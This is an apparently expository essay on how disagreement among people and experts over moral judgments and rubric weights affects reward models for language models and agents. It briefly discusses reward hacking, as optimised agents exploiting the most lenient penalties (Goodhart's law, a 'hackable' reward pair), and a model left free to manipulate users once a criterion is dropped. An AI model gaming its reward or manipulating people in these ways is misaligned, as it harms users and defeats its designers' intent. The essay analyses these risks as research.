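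Language models agree with one another more often than people do. In *TaP*, different models chose the same response more than 90% of the time, and agreement between a model and a person reached 90.33%. The paper concludes that the models' choices reliably reflect human preferences. But a model can match people better than they match one another without representing anyone's minority views. Suppose each person independently gives the more popular answer 89% of the time. Two people will then agree on 0.89² + 0.11², or about 80%, of pairs, while a model that always gives the popular answer will agree with each person 89% of the time.

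People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared responses from an assistant that can use what it remembers about a user. Ten of them repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The rate was 59% when the first preference had been slight, which implies about 74% for the rest. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

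If a researcher found 68% agreement between different people on this task, it would therefore be no evidence that their preferences differed.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the strong preferences to test its models. This gives cleaner data, but a study of moral rewards would lose useful information by doing the same, because differences in people's exchange rates often lead to different choices in close calls.

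### Why comparisons don't determine magnitudes

Ratings and direct comparisons can also contradict each other. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected ratings and comparisons from people and from the language model GPT-3.5. Sometimes the response with the higher rating lost the direct comparison. The average gap in ratings was largest when the two methods agreed, so the contradictions tended to involve responses of similar quality. This resembles the kidney studies, in which people mostly changed their minds about close choices. A designer who gives lying a penalty of 4 and breaking a promise a penalty of 5 might say, when asked directly, that the lie is worse.

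Perfectly consistent comparisons have a deeper limitation, which *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves as a theorem. Designers A and C can illustrate the proof. Suppose there are two language models and two prompts:

- On the first prompt, model 1 tells 20 lies and model 2 tells none.
- On the second prompt, model 1 harms nobody and model 2 causes an injury.

A and C both prefer model 2's response to the first prompt and model 1's response to the second. But A thinks an injury is as bad as 50 lies and so prefers model 1 overall, while C thinks an injury is as bad as 10 lies and so prefers model 2. Any method that uses only their comparisons of responses must recommend the same model to both, so it will be wrong for one of them. More comparisons of the same kind won't help, because A and C will keep giving the same answers.

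The theorem applies when people compare responses to one prompt at a time. A direct choice between 20 lies and one injury would still separate A from C. Real datasets also contain some information about magnitude, because annotators split more evenly on some pairs than on others. But as the example of the poisoner shows, the split measures how many people prefer a response, not how much better it is.

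Numerical ratings can record how far apart two actions are, but the ends of the scale limit that distance. In another experiment by Wynn and colleagues, 20 people rated how ethical 50 actions were, from 0 for very immoral to 100 for very virtuous, and the average became an agent's reward. If one of those actions, stomping on the vegetables in your own garden, scored 30, a killing could score at most 30 points lower.

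The agent also earns a positive reward for nearly any action, however immoral. This was harmless in the experiment because the agent had to pick one of ten actions each time and earned the most by picking the most ethical one. An agent that could choose how many actions to take would have a reason to keep doing slightly immoral things, much as the agent in the hunger task had a reason to stay at the water.

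Averaging also hid the differences between the raters. The agent's simulated feedback had a standard deviation of one point out of 100 around the average, far less than one person's moral ratings can vary from week to week.

### Careless answers and lasting differences

Researchers can remove some careless answers before they measure agreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements (16%) because they were incomplete, came from people who failed attention checks, or showed other signs of abnormal behaviour. The remaining disagreement still includes both random variation in a person's answers from one occasion to the next and lasting differences between people.

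One way to separate real disagreement from carelessness is to look for patterns across groups, which takes many raters per item. In the crowd study of Jiminy Cricket, each excerpt had five raters and 27% of the workers were conservative, so an average excerpt had only one or two conservative raters. If one of them gave an unusual answer, the reason could have been politics or tiredness. With 100 raters per excerpt, about 27 would be conservative. If they differed from the others on every excerpt about theft, for example, carelessness would be an unlikely explanation, since there is no reason for careless answers to depend on both the rater's politics and the type of wrong.

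*PluriHarms* (2026) looks for patterns of this kind in ratings of how harmful different prompts are. Its statistical model includes the features of each prompt, the traits of each annotator and the interactions between them, which show whether people with a given trait give more or less weight to a certain kind of harm. Race or ethnicity, sexual orientation and political affiliation affected how much weight people gave to harm to children. Some personal values made people more sensitive to sexual content but less sensitive to unfairness and harm to children.

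*PluriHarms* concludes that systematic disagreement is not simply noise. The interaction effects are statistically clear but look small, with coefficients around 0.03. If these are standardised, each explains only about 0.1% of the variance in ratings. That would fit the jury research, in which demographic groups hardly differed. Comparing groups also can't detect lasting disagreements within a group.

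### A reward model for each person

Blair, Larson and Law (2025) modelled each annotator separately in two small studies at a Canadian university, reported in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. In the first, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples among its neighbours' orchards behaved respectfully. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should endanger in an unavoidable accident. Everyone in each study labelled the same 50 scenarios. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.34 in the first study and 0.46 in the second.

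To build a personal reward model, a language model first discusses a few examples with the participant. It suggests which features seem to matter to them, mentions others they could consider, and asks for their reaction. A language model then reads the conversation and predicts how the participant would label new scenarios. For respect, the predictions had a balanced accuracy of 68% with the reflective discussion and 59% without it, where guessing gives 50%. For the car, accuracy was 65% with the discussion and 53% without it. The system used GPT-3.5, so a current model would probably do better.

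The conversations also show why people disagreed. Participants used 12 features in total to judge respect. One participant looked only at whether the agent stayed in its own quarter of the grid, while three others each considered seven features. Only one pair of participants used the same set. Participants had more in common when they judged the car. Eight of the nine considered the number of casualties, and eight considered whether anyone had broken traffic rules.

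Blair and colleagues also trained conventional neural networks, some on one person's labels and some on everyone's. Pooling the labels should help if people disagreed only because of random error, since the errors would tend to cancel out, but it could make the predictions worse if people had different standards.

| Network | One person's labels | Everyone's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | 59% | 48% |
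| Car, from a list of features | 79% | 77% |
| Car, from images | 67% | 77% |

The researchers interpret the result for respect as a sign of fundamental differences in values. But the participants agreed with each other more often than chance, so a network that had learned the majority's view should have scored above 50%. The network scored 48%, which suggests that it learned poorly. It had 21 times as many labels as the individual networks, but those labels all covered the same few dozen scenarios. The features that participants described are better evidence that their standards differed.

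Personal reward models avoid averaging away one person's values, but these can't represent exchange rates, because each gives a scenario only a 1 if it fits the person's values or a 0 if it doesn't. Designers A and C both object to lying and to injuring people, so their personal models could be identical without showing how many lies each designer considers as bad as one injury.

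## Point values in the rubrics that train and test language models

A rubric can do what a bare yes or no can't, which is to attach a number to a lie. It is a list of criteria for marking a response, such as "warns the user about the danger" or "recommends a lie". Each criterion has a rubric weight, the points a response gains or loses by meeting it. A judge, usually another language model, reads the response and answers yes or no for each criterion. The score is a normalised weighted sum:

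score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total of the positive weights)

A response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to test language models on legal and financial questions. The same sum can serve as a reward, an approach known as Rubrics as Rewards. A model writes several responses to a prompt, the judge marks them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The weight for recommending a lie is then a moral reward, like the penalties designers A, B and C wrote.

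### One set of verdicts, two rankings

Suppose someone at a party asks a chatbot what to do about a drunk friend who is about to drive home. Answer 1 is to hide the car keys and claim they are lost. Answer 2 is to have a kind and honest talk, with no plan for what to do if the friend won't listen. Two designers, D and E, use the same three criteria:

| Criterion | D's weight | E's weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
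|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a practical way to stop the friend driving | +10 | +10 | Yes | No |
| Recommends lying to the friend | −5 | −7 | Yes | No |
| Suggests how to protect the friendship | +4 | +4 | No | Yes |

With D's weights, hiding the keys scores (10 − 5)/14 = 0.36 and the honest talk scores 4/14 = 0.29. With E's weights, hiding the keys scores (10 − 7)/14 = 0.21, so the honest talk scores higher. D and E agree on which criteria are good and bad, and on which matters most, second most and least, but they differ by two points on the lie.

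The gaps between the scores are small, but training can enlarge them. GRPO standardises rewards within a group of responses, so if these were the only two answers, the higher-scoring one would get +1 and the other −1 under either set of weights. A model trained with D's weights would therefore learn to recommend the lie, while one trained with E's would learn not to.

The judge's verdicts are the same for both designers. Even if a second judge agreed with every verdict, D and E would still train different models. Reports on rubrics often give a figure for agreement between graders, which is easy to misread as agreement about the weights. In *PRBench*, for example, two experts marked which criteria two models' answers met on 101 tasks, with a kappa of 0.589. Two of the three language models tested as judges agreed with the experts about equally well (0.603 and 0.605). These figures measure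 how reliably people and models can tell whether an answer meets a criterion, not whether the criterion deserves 5 points or 7.

### One author and one reviewer

The largest set of weighted moral rubrics is in *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a test of how language models reason about moral dilemmas. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a nonzero weight from −3 ("critically detrimental") to +3 ("critically important").

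To check the grading, two experts independently marked whether three models' answers met the criteria in 100 of the dilemmas. Their agreement was high for moral material, with a kappa of 0.75. But the criteria are meant to be objective and specific, such as whether an answer "identifies that Alex is the strongest climber", so grading mostly required careful reading rather than moral judgement.

The weights had no comparable check. One expert wrote each rubric, and another, who could see the author's weights, reviewed it. The reviewer could add, edit or remove criteria and suggest new weights. The instructions for authors and reviewers include no step in which a second expert weights the criteria independently. Some GiveWell staff seem to have started from a published figure when they valued fistula, and a reviewer who sees a +2 could easily be anchored the same way. The share of weights that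 reviewers changed would give a rough lower bound on disagreement, but the description of the review doesn't include it.

Even an independent check of the weights would need careful interpretation. About 46% of the weights are +2 and 33% are +3, so two experts who picked weights at random in the published proportions would match on 34% of criteria. The narrow spread of weights would also lower an intraclass correlation, even if the experts hardly disagreed.

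*MoReBench* tested whether its rubrics favour one side of a dilemma. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote high-quality arguments for one conclusion and another group argued for the opposite. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, with no statistically significant difference. This suggests that the rubrics as a whole don't favour one side, although opposite biases in individual dilemmas could cancel out in the averages. The test also used only one set of weights, so it doesn't show how the arguments would have scored under a different expert's weights.

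### What three points buy

In *MoReBench*, a response scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it does the reverse. This amounts to

score = 100 × (weight of positive criteria met + weight of negative criteria avoided) / (total weight, ignoring signs)

One published rubric concerns a research expedition in the Himalayas. A climber, Alex, shows early signs of altitude sickness near the summit, and the leader must decide whether to turn back. The rubric has 18 positive criteria worth 45 points in total and two negative criteria worth 3 points each. One of the negative criteria penalizes recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague, Maya.

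A response that recommended abandoning the sick climber but did everything else right would score (45 + 3)/51, or 94 out of 100. Noticing that Alex is the strongest climber is worth 2 points, and so is mentioning the threat to grant funding, so a response would lose more points by leaving out both than by making that recommendation. Yet the instructions define −3 as an error so severe that it makes a response "actively harmful, deeply unethical", or invalidates its reasoning.

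Whoever wrote this rubric probably doesn't think that two missing remarks are worse than abandoning Alex. The scale doesn't allow a larger difference, because the heaviest weight is only three times the lightest. Jiminy Cricket's three severity levels had the same limit. The weights also differ from penalties, since experts had to rate how important each criterion was to a perfect response, not how bad an outcome was. That may be adequate for comparing models' reasoning, but in a reward function it would let a model make up for dangerous advice by being thorough.

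### The same task for language models

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) reanalysed the benchmark after its creators concluded that models reason poorly about morality. They had language models write a weighted rubric for each dilemma, as the experts had done, using the same scale from −3 to +3. This is close to having several designers work independently, except that most of them are models.

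A judge then checked whether each point in the human rubric also appeared in the model's rubric. On 100 dilemmas, rubrics by three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the human content, with heavier criteria counting for more. The same models' answers to the dilemmas scored 68 to 72 against the human rubrics. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can identify far more of the moral considerations than they include in their answers.

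The capture test may be lenient, though. A much smaller model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, captured 81.2%, almost as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a stricter comparison of text similarity, only 53.5% of the human concepts across all 500 public dilemmas had a close match. Zhu and Lazar warn that text similarity is a poor guide to moral meaning, so the true overlap could be much higher.

Leaving a criterion out of a rubric gives it a weight of zero, so rubrics with different criteria also disagree about weights. In one dilemma, a journalist wonders whether to write about a beloved band after allegations against its singer. Only the human rubric included the unfairness of punishing the other band members, and only GPT-5.4's included the journalist's possible bias as a lifelong fan. Each omission is a bigger disagreement than if one rubric gave a criterion +2 and the other gave it +3.

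Zhu and Lazar don't report how well human and model weights agree when both rubrics make the same point. They print five matched pairs of criteria, with equal weights in three and weights one step apart in two. For the legal risks of retracting a disputed research paper, for example, the human expert gave +1 and the model +2. The five pairs were chosen to illustrate differences in wording, so they can't support a general estimate. But anyone with the data could calculate the agreement across all 5,181 matched pairs, since each has a human weight and a model weight. The result would be some of the most direct evidence available on how far designers agree, though it would compare people with models rather than with each other.

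The wording of a criterion can also matter more than its weight. In a dilemma about taking a German shepherd to college, the human criterion was that a response "honestly assesses" whether a small room is "suitable and humane" for the dog. The model's criterion was that a response considers the dog's welfare and whether the campus is suitable. Both had a weight of +2, but the judge decided that the same response met only the model's criterion. Across all the matched pairs, responses met 81.4% of the human criteria and 89.4% of the model criteria.

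Zhu and Lazar then had GPT-5.4 find and rewrite human criteria that were tied too closely to one line of argument, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The process changed 44% of the criteria and was meant to leave their weights unchanged. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

They take this as evidence that the original rubrics understated the models' ability. That is partly convincing, because the experts' instructions called for general criteria. But some of the rewriting made the criteria easier to meet. One criterion had required a response to describe the bad precedent of ignoring a therapist's advice, and the new version only requires it to address the importance of the advice and the user's reasons for hesitating. Five models that Zhu and Lazar tested separately met 52% to 59% of the changed criteria before the rewrite and 94% to 97% afterwards. A criterion that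 nearly every response meets has little effect on training, whatever its weight.

### Checking the criteria but not the weights

The procedure for choosing weights in *PRBench* is more careful. Its 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks. For each one, they first chose one of six severity levels and then a whole number within that level's range:

| Level | Range |
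|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 |
| Important | +4 to +7 |
| Slightly important | +1 to +3 |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 |
| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 |

Akyürek and colleagues expect this to make the weights less noisy. This is sensible because people tend to agree more about rough categories than about numbers they choose freely. Still, two experts who choose the same level can assign weights that differ by a factor of 1.75 for a detrimental criterion and 3 for a slightly detrimental one. D's −5 and E's −7 for the lie are both in the "detrimental" range, so this procedure wouldn't have prevented their models from learning opposite answers.

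The legal experts also used the ends of the scale more often than the financial experts did. They may give more extreme weights to equally serious mistakes, or legal mistakes may be more serious. The experts wrote rubrics for different questions, so the weights alone don't show which explanation is right.

*PRBench* reports 93.9% agreement between experts on the validity of its rubrics. Experts who had not written the task marked "agree" or "disagree" for each criterion, according to whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant. The description of this check doesn't mention weights, so the figure is good evidence that the criteria are reasonable but almost no evidence about how many points each should carry. An expert could agree that a criterion about disclosing risks belongs in the rubric while thinking that it deserves 9 points instead of 4.

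### Weights against a simulated panel

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, tested weights more directly. They took 60 rubrics by human experts, half for professional work and half for tasks on a computer's command line. A panel of five then voted on whether each criterion was essential. The content validity ratio turns the votes into a number from −1 to 1:

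CVR = (essential votes − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the size of the panel. Four votes out of five give (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6. For each rubric, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the sizes of the weights and these ratios. If the experts had given the most points to the criteria that the panel considered most essential, the correlation would be close to 1.

The correlation between a criterion's weight and how essential the panel rated it averaged 0.195 across the 48 rubrics where it could be calculated. It was negative in 10 of those rubrics, meaning that heavier weights tended to go to criteria the panel rated less essential. The correlation could not be calculated for the other 12 rubrics because the panel rated all the criteria in each one equally.

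GPT-5.5 simulated the "expert panel" described in the abstract by inventing five personas for each task, such as a cardiologist or a compliance officer, each with a one-line profile. No human experts voted, so the 0.195 compares human weights with a language model's judgments. A low value could mean that the human experts chose poor weights, that the model was wrong about what was essential, or that their priorities were different but reasonable.

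Some of the ten backwards rubrics may also be due to chance. Five votes allow only six ratios, and a correlation based on a short list of criteria is very imprecise. The published test statistic implies that the 48 correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.30. If the rubrics had about 12 criteria each, chance alone would produce that much variation around a weak positive correlation. The study is better evidence that weights and votes are loosely related than that a fifth of expert rubrics are backwards. It also covers no moral dilemmas and does not distinguish rewards from penalties.

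Aich and colleagues also calculated how much of its score a response could keep if it failed one criterion that most of the panel considered essential but did everything else right. The worst cases for each rubric averaged 95%, close to the 94% for abandoning Alex. When the researchers moved weight from essential criteria to inessential ones without changing the text, 16 of 17 other measures of rubric quality didn't change. Checks based only on the criteria's text, like the one behind the 93.9% in *PRBench*, can't be expected to catch bad weights.

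### Estimating the weights again

If experts' weights are doubtful, a designer could count every criterion equally, which often works surprisingly well. Several methods from 2026 try to improve on equal weighting, but none of their tests focuses on moral rubrics.

In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask a language model which criterion in each pair from a rubric is more important, presenting each pair in both orders. If the model picks the same criterion both times, they record it as α times as important as the other, where α is a fixed number they choose. Otherwise they treat the two as equal. They then calculate the weights that best fit these ratios (the principal eigenvector of the table of comparisons), and prompt the model to reconsider if too many of its answers contradict each other.

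They tested the weights on six existing datasets by checking how often the higher-scoring response was also the preferred one. Accuracy averaged 73.0% with equal weights, 73.2% with weights that a language model assigned directly, and 75.7% with the new weights, which beat equal weights in all six datasets. The researchers set α separately for each dataset, which may make the gain look slightly larger than it would be on new data. Training with the new weights also usually produced better models. But they had removed any weights that came with the rubrics, so the results don't show whether the method sets better weights than experts do.

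The method has a more basic problem with moral penalties, because it compares only which outcome is worse, not by how much. Designers A and C rank their four wrongs in the same order, so they would get identical weights. With four outcomes in a clear order, the method makes a killing α^1.5 times as bad as a lie, which is 2.8 times if α is 2 and about 32 times if α is 10. Getting A's ratio of 1,000 would take an α of 100. The ratio therefore depends on the α the researchers choose, not on anyone's view of killing and lying. Accuracy in the tests hardly changed once α was 2 or more, which suggests that the order of importance matters much more than the exact ratios for choosing between ordinary responses.

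### Dropping criteria that the judge can't apply

*RAR²* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team and three universities, keeps the original weights but removes criteria on which the judge is unreliable. The judge marks each response several times. If its verdicts keep changing, apparent differences between responses may be noise, and training would reward the model for luck. The method uses the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the average verdict. If repeated verdicts on the same response correlate at 0.2, for example, the average of four has a reliability of 0.5. The method keeps a criterion if there is sufficient confidence that the reliability is at least 0.5, meaning that real differences between responses account for at least half the variation in the average verdicts.

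Unreliable verdicts made up more than 40% of the training signal on medical conversations from the benchmark HealthBench. Compared with a reward that used every criterion, one that dropped these verdicts raised the average score across five test sets from 30.6 to 33.7 for a smaller model and from 43.9 to 47.5 for a larger one. The final tests used the full rubrics. Both rewards used the same assigned weights, so the improvement over the plain weighted sum can't show that those weights were right.

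More stable verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate. When the judge always gave its most probable answer, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with human experts fell by more than 15%. Dropping unstable criteria could also be dangerous for moral rewards. "Manipulates the user" is harder to apply than "mentions a deadline", so the method might drop the criterion about manipulation and leave the model free to manipulate. *RAR²* lets designers protect a criterion for normative reasons, but deciding which criteria are too important to drop is again a judgement about what they are worth.

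*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the weighted sum with a statistical model that estimates a response's overall quality from the full pattern of verdicts, and uses that estimate as the reward. The model treats criteria like exam questions, which differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong candidates from weak ones. The researchers distinguish how much a criterion should count from how much its verdict helps in estimating quality. A ban on helping poisoners, for example, should count heavily, but it doesn't help rank the responses if all of them obey it.

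Models trained this way met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than models trained on the assigned points. This is weak evidence against the assigned points, because the researchers trained only one model per condition. The measure also counted all criteria equally, so models trained on the assigned points could not score higher by focusing on the heavily weighted ones.

The method also assumes that every criterion measures the same underlying quality, so that a better response is more likely to meet each of them. This is plausible for a science question, where someone who understands the topic will tend to get most parts right, but much less so for the drunk friend, where the most effective answer was the dishonest one. D and E disagree about what quality is, so no estimate of overall quality can settle whether stopping the friend from driving is worth the lie.

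## How much the disagreement changes what an agent does

The size of the gap between designers' numbers matters less than whether the agent ever faces a choice where those numbers rank the options differently. Designers D and E differed by only two points on the lie about the car keys, yet their models learned opposite answers. Much larger differences can have no effect. Designer A subtracts 1,000 points for a killing and Designer C subtracts 30, but both their agents would tell a lie to avoid injuring someone, because both designers subtract 1 point for the lie and either 50 or 10 for the injury. Designer B's agent would do the same, because B subtracts 2 points for the lie and 100 for the injury.

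### Thresholds in the running example

Suppose the agent can either do nothing and earn 0, or take an action that earns 10 points and has a probability p of killing someone. With A's numbers, the expected reward for acting is

10 − 1,000p

which is above zero as long as p is below 10/1,000, or 1%. For B the limit is 10/2,000, or 0.5%, and for C it is 10/30, or about 33%. Each limit is an indifference probability, with doing nothing as the safe alternative. The same division gives the highest risk of each other wrong that an agent would accept for 10 points:

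| Wrong | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing someone | 1% | 0.5% | 33% |
| Injuring someone | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| Destroying property | Any | 100% | Any |
| Lying | Any | Any | Any |

All three agents act when the risk of killing is 0.1% and refuse when it is 40%. Only B's agent refuses between 0.5% and 1%, and only C's agent acts between 1% and 33%. In general, an agent acts when the risk is below a limit of g/w, where g is the number of points the action earns and w is the penalty for the wrong it risks. Two designers' agents behave differently only when the risk lies between their two limits.

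Close to a limit, a tiny change in the penalty can reverse the agent's choice, but neither designer would think the reversal matters much. At a risk of 0.7%, A's agent acts for an expected gain of 3 points, while B's refuses because acting has an expected loss of 4. The disagreement is more serious when the limits are far apart. At a risk of 20%, C's agent acts for an expected gain of 4 points, but by A's numbers the same choice has an expected loss of 190.

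*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a formal version of this idea that Skalse and other researchers proposed in 2022. A pair of reward functions is "hackable" relative to a set of policies if they rank two policies in the set in strictly opposite order. If an agent can only choose between lying and injuring someone, no two of our three designers' functions form a hackable pair. If it can accept or decline a job with a 5% risk of killing someone, A's and C's functions do. Skalse and colleagues explain that when every possible policy is available, a pair is not hackable only if both functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Almost any real difference between designers therefore matters in some situation, and the practical question is how often the agent faces such situations.

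### Counting the decisions that designers agree on

A simple measure is the share of decisions on which all the designers' rewards pick the same action:

share agreed = (decisions with the same best action for every designer) / (all decisions)

For an agent that acts over many steps, the best action is the one with the highest expected return.

How often designers agree depends heavily on which decisions a researcher includes. Suppose each decision is whether to accept some risk of killing for 10 points, and the risks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to certainty. A, B and C then agree on about 70% of decisions, and A and B agree on 95%. The three always agree if every risk is below one in a thousand, and never all agree if every risk is between 1% and 30%. The same designers could therefore agree on almost every decision for an agent that sorts email but on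 very few for one that recommends dangerous operations.

Adding a designer can never raise the share of decisions on which all designers agree, so a researcher comparing panels of different sizes should average over pairs of designers. It would also help to report how much reward is at stake in each disagreement, by each designer's numbers, because rare disagreements can still matter. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day with 99.9% agreement makes one disputed choice a day, and that choice could kill somebody.

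A high share of agreement doesn't show that the numbers are right. Knox and colleagues compared driving with staying parked under nine reward functions. The nine agree at any ordinary level of risk, but all are too lenient.

### The case for rough weights

One can reasonably argue that designers worry too much about exact numbers. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes attempts to predict how highly a psychology department would rate its graduate students, using their test scores, their grades and the selectivity of their colleges. The admissions committee's judgements correlated at .19 with the later ratings. Statistically fitted weights achieved a correlation of .38 on new data. Putting the three variables on a common scale and adding them did best, at .48. Randomly drawn weights with the right signs averaged .39.

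Weights near the best ones give almost the same results as the best ones, which is usually called a flat maximum. Different weighted sums of the same variables tend to resemble each other. In Dawes's example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at .80 when X and Y are uncorrelated, even though they reverse the importance of the two variables.

Wainer (1976) states as a theorem in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* that if the true weights of k uncorrelated predictors are equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, replacing them all with 0.5 loses, on average, less than k/96 of the variance. Stillwell and Edwards (1979) mention in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* that this estimate contains errors. The average squared distance from the middle of an interval 0.5 wide is 1/48, so the loss should be k/48, which is still small at about 8% for four predictors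 instead of 4%.

If this argument carried over to moral rewards, disagreement about the size of penalties would matter little, since designers nearly always agree on whether an outcome deserves one. Equal weights also did nearly as well as more careful ones on ordinary rubrics. But the argument requires variables that are on a common scale, point in a known direction, and are not negatively correlated. Wainer's figure also assumes weights that differ by at most a factor of three, while A's heaviest penalty is 1,000 times the lightest.

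It is possible to check how much this last condition matters. For uncorrelated outcomes that vary equally, the squared correlation between a weighted total and an equally weighted one is

R² = (Σw)² / (k·Σw²)

Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, finds that the correlation between weighted and equally weighted totals never falls below about 0.79 when the weights are simple ranks and there are up to ten attributes. For A's four penalties the correlation is 0.28, so equal weights would be a poor substitute. C's penalties would be a good substitute, because under the same assumptions totals calculated with A's and C's numbers correlate at 0.96. The correlation is this high because the penalty for killing is much larger than the others in both sets.

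### Gains and harms that pull against each other

The bigger problem for the equal-weights argument is negative correlation between the things a designer values. A designer doesn't need exact penalties to reject an action that earns less than another and also kills more people. Once the designer discards such actions, more of one good thing means less of another among the rest. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argues that this makes the equal-weights argument unsuitable for most decisions, because predicting how good all the options are is a different task from picking the best one.

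In a simulation described by Stillwell and Edwards, David Seaver scored 1,000 options on five attributes, once with very unequal weights and once with equal weights. The two sets of scores correlated at .75 across all the options, but only at .51 across the 100 that no other option beat on every attribute. Even a high correlation doesn't guarantee the right choice. In another of Stillwell and Edwards's examples, two sets of scores for four cars correlate at .90 but rank different cars first, and the buyer who uses equal weights loses 17% of the available value.

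Both sides of this debate discuss the Denver police's choice of a bullet. In 1974 the police wanted one that was more likely to stop an attacker from shooting back, and opponents feared that it would cause worse injuries. Policymakers couldn't agree on how to weigh these concerns. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, suggested weighting them equally, had ballistics experts score the bullets, and found one that the city council and the other parties accepted. Dawes presents this as a success for simple weights.

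McClelland reexamined the scores and found that only three of the 80 bullets could win under any weights. The scores below run from 0 for the worst of the three to 1 for the best.

| Weight on stopping an attacker | Winning bullet's score for stopping | Winning bullet's score for avoiding injury |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.33 to 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| 0.54 to 1 | 1 | 0 |

Three people with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 would therefore choose three different bullets. At a weight of 0.7, the compromise bullet is worth 0.7 × 0.28 + 0.3 × 0.86 = 0.45, and the most effective one 0.70. Equal weights helped settle the argument, but the choice of bullet still depended heavily on the weights.

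According to McClelland, losses are usually small as long as the weights are in the right order. In one example with a moderate trade-off, the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Equal weights lose 10% of the available value and reversed weights lose 40%, but any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 for the smaller weight loses at most 5%. A, B and C put the four wrongs in the same order, which might suggest that their agents would behave similarly.

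Designers can agree on which outcomes are worse and still order McClelland's weights differently. Those weights apply to attributes scaled from the worst available option to the best, so they depend on how much an outcome varies between options as well as how bad it is. The gravest outcomes are rare, and their probabilities usually vary very little. Suppose one option involves a lie and the other involves no lie but a risk of killing that is 0.2 percentage points higher. A subtracts 1,000 × 0.002 = 2 points for the extra risk, twice as much as for the lie. C subtracts 30 × 0.002 = 0.06 points, so the lie counts about 17 times as much as the risk. A and C agree that killing is worse than lying, but in this decision their weights are in opposite orders, which is the case where McClelland found the largest losses.

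### How optimisation enlarges a difference

These examples involve a choice between a few fixed options, but a trained agent can search through a huge number and will tend to find the ones where its designer set the numbers most leniently. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, connects this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. On this view, an agent under enough optimisation pressure will eventually exploit any imperfect reward.

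A small model shows how quickly the effect can grow. Suppose an agent chooses how much to hurry. Hurrying at level v earns 0.1v points and creates a v²-in-20,000 risk of killing someone. With a penalty of w for killing, the expected reward is

0.1v − w·v²/20,000

which is highest when v = 1,000/w.

| Designer | Penalty for killing | Best level of hurry | Risk of killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2,000 | 0.5 | 1 in 80,000 |
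| A | 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| C | 30 | 33 | 1 in 18 |

B's penalty is twice A's, and B's agent takes a quarter of the risk that A's agent takes. C's penalty is about a thirty-third of A's, and C's agent takes about 1,100 times as much risk as A's. Risk varies with the inverse square of the penalty here because we assumed that risk rises with the square of speed, so another environment could enlarge the difference more or less. But if an agent can adjust its behaviour continuously, it won't behave exactly the same way across any wide range of penalties.

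The effect of a twofold difference in one penalty grows when the choice is repeated. If a job with a 0.7% risk of killing someone comes up 1,000 times, A's agent will accept it every time and kill about seven people, while B's agent will kill nobody.

### Bounds on the lost reward

Regret is the reward an agent loses, by one designer's numbers, because it optimised another designer's numbers instead. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on it that uses their EPIC distance, D, which ignores differences of scale and shaping:

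regret under R_A ≤ 16·K·‖R_A‖·D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R_A‖ measures the overall size of A's rewards and γ is the discount rate. K reflects how well the situations used to calculate the distance cover what the two trained agents do. If an agent often visits situations that the researcher rarely sampled, K is large and the guarantee is weak.

The limit can be too loose to be useful. In the one-step choice among the designers' five outcomes, with equal coverage of each, K is 5. The limit is then more than 80 points, even though the distance between A and B is tiny. The real regret is zero, because both agents finish the task for 10 points. With a discount rate of 0.99, the last factor alone would make the limit 100 times as large.

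Coverage is a more serious problem when harms are rare. To test their method, Gleave and colleagues built a deliberately misleading reward called Mirage for an agent that has to get round a wall. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. When they sampled situations by moving at random, Mirage was only 0.017 from the true reward, closer than a learned reward at 0.036. But agents trained on Mirage scored an average of −30.4, compared with −5.5 for those trained on the learned reward and −5.2 for those trained on the true reward. When they sampled from a mixture of random and expert behaviour instead, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397.

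Killing could easily be a rare case where a large error barely changes the average. Suppose a researcher compares A's rewards with a copy that replaces A's 1,000-point penalty for killing with C's 30-point penalty, and a killing happens in one of every 100,000 test cases. The average error is 970/100,000, or about 0.01 points, which looks negligible. But an agent trained on the copy would still accept a job that earns 10 points and has a 20% chance of killing someone. Under A's rewards, each such job loses 190 points on average.

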